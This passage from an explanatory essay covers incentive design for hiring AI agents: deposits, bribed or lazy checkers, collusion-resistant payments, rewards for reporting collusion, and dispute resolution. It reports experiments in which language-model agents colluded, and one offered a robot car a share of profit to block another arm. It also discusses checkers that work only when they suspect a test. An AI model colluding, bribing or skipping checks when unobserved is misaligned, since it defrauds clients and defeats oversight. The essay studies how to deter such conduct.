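B may find it cheaper to pay D to approve the skipped work. If they agree on this before the job starts, B will offer at most $80, the amount it saves by skipping the work. Suppose D earns $20 for the check and puts down a deposit of *S* dollars. A second checker repeats 10% of D's checks, and D loses both its pay and its deposit if the second checker finds that it approved bad work. D is better off refusing an $80 bribe when 0.1 × (20 + *S*) exceeds 80, so its deposit must exceed $780, which is 39 times its pay for the check.

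B will offer more if D has already found the skipped work, because B then stands to lose its $120 fee and its $280 deposit. If D approves the work anyway, B loses that $400 only if the second checker looks, so the approval is worth up to $360 to B. D's deposit would now have to exceed $3,580. B's deposit makes cheating less attractive, but it also raises the bribe B will pay once it has cheated.

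Repeating half of D's checks would lower these two figures to $140 and $380, and raise the average cost of second checks from $2 to $10 a job. A can also keep D's identity secret until D has delivered its verdict, so that B doesn't know whom to bribe.

The second checker could take a bribe too. A can end the chain of checkers by doing the second checks itself, because A gains nothing by approving bad work. But A could gain by rejecting good work, so B needs the right to contest the result.

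### Who is shut out and who loses unfairly

A deposit of $280 is seven times B's profit on the job. Borrowing that amount for a month at 10% a year would cost only $2.33, but a new company may have nobody to borrow from, and with 20 such jobs under way it would need $5,600. One deposit can't safely cover all 20 jobs, because the company could cheat on every job and lose the deposit only once. Large suppliers will find the money more easily, and collusion is hard to prevent in a market with only a few large suppliers.

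*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) also points out that an unlimited penalty would deter all cheating but would require an unlimited deposit.

An underwriter could make up part of the difference. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a design in which the client pays a premium, the worker puts up collateral, and an underwriter compensates the client if the job fails. The underwriter could accept less collateral from a small supplier whose work it knows, but it would then need its own way to tell a failed job from a false claim.

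Deposits also make the checker's mistakes more expensive. Suppose A checks one job in five and always catches skipped work, but wrongly fails one in ten of the honest jobs it checks. An honest B then loses its pay and deposit on 2% of its jobs. Skipping the work raises that chance to 20%, an increase of only 18 percentage points, so the deposit has to rise to about $324 to deter it. The larger deposit also increases B's loss from each error. On average, the errors cost an honest B $8.89 a job, or 22% of its profit.

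A can limit the damage by taking the deposit only after a second, independent check confirms the failure. For an ordinary mistake, it can withhold payment for the bad record without taking the deposit.

### Checkers who stop checking

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* distinguishes malicious checkers, which do the check and misreport the result, from lazy ones, which report a result without checking. Even without a bribe, a checker has an incentive to be lazy, because skipping the check saves it work.

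Suppose the check costs D $15, and A offers D a bonus for each bad job it finds. If one job in 100 is bad, the bonus has to exceed $1,500 for checking to be profitable, and if one in 10,000 is bad, it has to exceed $150,000. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves the general result, known as the *verifier's dilemma*, that any fixed cap on the reward for catching cheating becomes too low to cover the cost of checking as cheating becomes rarer. Checks that deter cheating therefore remove the checkers' incentive to check, and cheating becomes profitable again once they stop.

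*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) describes an early example of this problem on the Ethereum blockchain, where computers called miners then competed to add the next block of transactions. A miner that stopped to verify a long computation fell behind, so its operator had a reason to skip the verification.

Planting errors is the most direct remedy. If A alters records in 20% of the jobs it gives D, and D loses its pay and deposit when it misses the changes, a deposit of only $55 makes checking worthwhile for D. D's incentive no longer depends on how often B cheats. *It Takes Two* finds that planted errors work against lazy checkers if the expected reward for finding them covers the cost of the check.

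A lazy checker might still do the work only when it suspects a test. Wang and colleagues' *VeriLLM* sends checks in the same format as ordinary requests, so a machine can't tell whether it is checking somebody's answer or producing a new one.

D could also save work by copying another checker's verdict. As with two workers on the same contract, collecting hashes of the verdicts before any verdict is revealed prevents copying, but it doesn't stop the checkers from agreeing on a verdict privately.

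### Paying for agreement

A client organisation could hire two agents and pay them according to whether their answers agree. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes payments for two workers based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other. When both workers respond to the payments as intended, the client only has to compare their answers.

Agreement is less reliable evidence when workers report opinions. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of Alice, who hires a plumber and then reviews him. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%, and Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is good. A review site pays her $1.54 if she and another customer both report good work, $2.62 if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree.

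If the other customer is honest, Alice does best to be honest too. If she sees good work, she thinks there is an 87% chance that the other customer is satisfied. Reporting good work is then worth $1.34 to her, and reporting bad work $0.34. If she sees bad work, an honest report is worth $1.60 and a false one $0.60.

But the customers can earn more by lying together. At these prices an honest customer earns about $1.40 on average, compared with $1.54 if everyone always reports good work and $2.62 if everyone always reports bad work. Checkers paid this way could approve or reject all of B's records without opening any of them.

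To counter collusion, Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each report with at least four others and paying more when all but one of them match it than when all of them do. Even good plumbers occasionally disappoint a customer, so honest reports will often include one that differs. A group that always gives the same answer would therefore miss the higher payment.

How well such payments can resist collusion depends on how many participants collude, whether they can coordinate different lies, and whether they can pay each other. Jurca and Faltings consider resistance clearly impossible if one party controls every identity, because that party can choose all the reports and keep all the payments. Their model also assumes that the service has a fixed quality, but B could work carefully for one client and skip contracts for another.

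### Rewarding agents that report collusion

A can also try to turn colluders against each other. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for embodied agents, which control machines such as robots and vehicles.

Every agent pays an "honesty deposit" when it joins. A colluder can then report its group anonymously by putting up a second deposit of the same size. It signs the report with a *ring signature*, which proves that one member of a list signed but doesn't reveal which. The system's manager then checks whether the accused agents behave as the report predicts. If they do, they lose their deposits, and the first agent to send a valid report receives its partners' deposits. If they don't, the reporter loses its second deposit. A report that arrives after the collusion has caused damage earns nothing.

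If *n* colluders each deposit *S*, one who reports the others collects (*n* − 1)*S*. Reporting pays better than staying quiet if this exceeds the profit from colluding.

Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents sharing 1,000 tasks, with groups of two to five agents colluding. Each task paid 100, and both deposits were 1,000. When two agents physically blocked the others, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5% to 62.3%, and a valid report restored it to 70.5%. Agents that reported real collusion earned the most, while honest agents earned about 7,000 and malicious reporters about 6,000.

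These payoffs follow almost directly from the rules, since a malicious reporter earns the usual 7,000 and loses its deposit of 1,000. The simulations also included a reporter by design, so they don't show whether an agent would choose to report.

Another set of tests gives better evidence about that choice, because language models decided whether to collude. All three models colluded when there was no honesty deposit. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 2,000. At the highest randomness tested, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring all three models' collusion rates close to zero. With deposits of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%.

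The paper's theoretical guarantee requires a much larger deposit than the main simulations used. The deposit must be at least half the number of tasks times the profit on each task. For 1,000 tasks, that is 500 times the profit per task, so a deposit of 1,000 is enough only if an agent's profit is at most 2 on a task that pays 100.

Liu and colleagues also ran a demonstration with two robot arms and a small robot car. Without the reporting rules, one arm's model offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm. With the rules, the models avoided collusion, and some looked for a chance to report it.

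The scheme would be harder to use on B and D. The manager in the paper is honest and can watch the accused agents, while A can't see what happens on B's server. Anonymity also gives little protection in a group of two, because B would know that any report came from D. And A may only discover the collusion after delivery, when a report would no longer earn a reward.

A manager that makes mistakes could attract false reports. An agent that accuses four innocent agents gains 4,000 if the manager believes it and loses 1,000 if not, so lying is profitable on average when the manager believes more than one such report in five.

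### Limits on any system of rewards

Some goals conflict however carefully A sets the payments. Tang and Zhang (2023), in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, study networks in which somebody asks a question and each agent either answers it or passes it on. Everyone on the chain that leads to the answer can receive a reward. They prove that, for chains of three or more, no reward rule can have all three of these properties:

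- Everyone on the chain earns something.
- No agent gains by posing as several agents.
- No group of agents gains by posing as one.

Suppose, for example, that a single agent earns $12 for answering directly. If two agents on a chain earned more than $12 in total, the single agent would pose as two, and if they earned less, the two would pose as one. To prevent both, their total must be exactly $12. The same argument applies to a chain of three.

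The first agent on a chain of two could pose as two agents, so its reward must equal the combined rewards of the first and second places on a chain of three. The second agent could do the same, so its reward must equal those of the second and third places combined. The two agents' rewards total $12, and this total counts the second place twice. The three places on the longer chain also total $12 when each is counted once, so the second place must pay nothing, and the agent in the middle has no reason to pass on the question.

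Tang and Zhang propose one family of rules that can fully resist either false identities or collusion, and another that partly resists both. A can avoid this trade-off in its own job by paying B one agreed price and letting B pay E.

Deterrence can also become more expensive as A hires more workers. *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes payments that lead workers to report their own quality truthfully, so the client doesn't have to check it. In the paper's simulations, extra workers created more opportunities to misreport and collude, and the higher payments needed to prevent this could leave the client worse off. The design assumes that each worker's quality is fixed and that the client knows how common good workers are, which A would struggle to establish in an open market.

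### Who decides a dispute

Suppose D rejects B's records because they omit liability caps that appear in annexes, and B replies that the clause guide never mentioned annexes. A and B could let a program on a ledger decide the outcome, or they could rely on their contract and go to an arbitrator or a court.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, makes a strong case for the ledger. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement. It holds the payment and releases it when the agreed conditions are met. Xu describes it as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. B doesn't have to sue a foreign client over $120, and A can't delay a payment that is due. The method also suits very small payments, such as the $0.08 that C might charge to score a contract. Xu puts the minimum fee of an ordinary payment processor at $0.30.

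Xu also argues that agents need such a system because nobody can take them to court. This matters most when an agent has no identifiable owner, but A's agreement is with company B, which A can sue.

The smart contract can't settle the argument about annexes unless somebody wrote the answer into it beforehand. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) favour using blockchains for agents, but accept in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can't determine whether a model reasoned correctly or whether information is true. The ledger could prove that A and B signed the same version of the clause guide, that B delivered these records, and that D rejected them, but not whether D was right to reject them.

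A complete record may contain no breach. *RAILS* (2026) points out that an agent can make a valid, authorised payment to an honest seller, receive exactly what it asked for, and still harm its user by asking for the wrong thing, such as non-refundable flights for the wrong week.

An arbitrator can read the guide, ask what the parties meant by it, and choose an outcome between full payment and none. For example, B might have to add the missing clauses but keep its fee for the rest. The parties can pick an arbitrator who knows the field, and the hearing can be private, which matters when the evidence consists of A's contracts. A 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, commits most countries to enforcing foreign arbitration awards. But an arbitrator's fee can easily exceed $120, and the arbitrator usually has little power over outsiders such as E.

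Courts have the widest powers. They can order a company to produce its logs, require witnesses to testify, and reverse a payment obtained by fraud. They can also award more than the deposit. If E copied A's contracts and caused a loss of $500,000, B's $280 would cover almost none of it, but a court could make the companies responsible pay from their other assets. But a case can take years, and A has to know whom to sue.

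In Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the worker puts up a deposit, and the smart contract treats the job as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching sum. Software tries to resolve the dispute first. If it can't, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the smart contract carries out the ruling. An error found after the period ends still lowers the worker's reputation score.

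The matching sum discourages A from rejecting good work, but can also discourage fair complaints. If A gets back its $120 when it wins a challenge and loses $280 when it doesn't, a challenge pays only if A has more than a 70% chance of winning. If A also receives B's deposit when it wins, the threshold drops to about 41%, but A then has a reason to look for faults that aren't there. Sending forfeited deposits to somebody with no say in the dispute would remove that incentive. A and B could make fair complaints affordable by agreeing on a smaller sum for A, or on an arbitrator with a low fixed fee that the loser pays.
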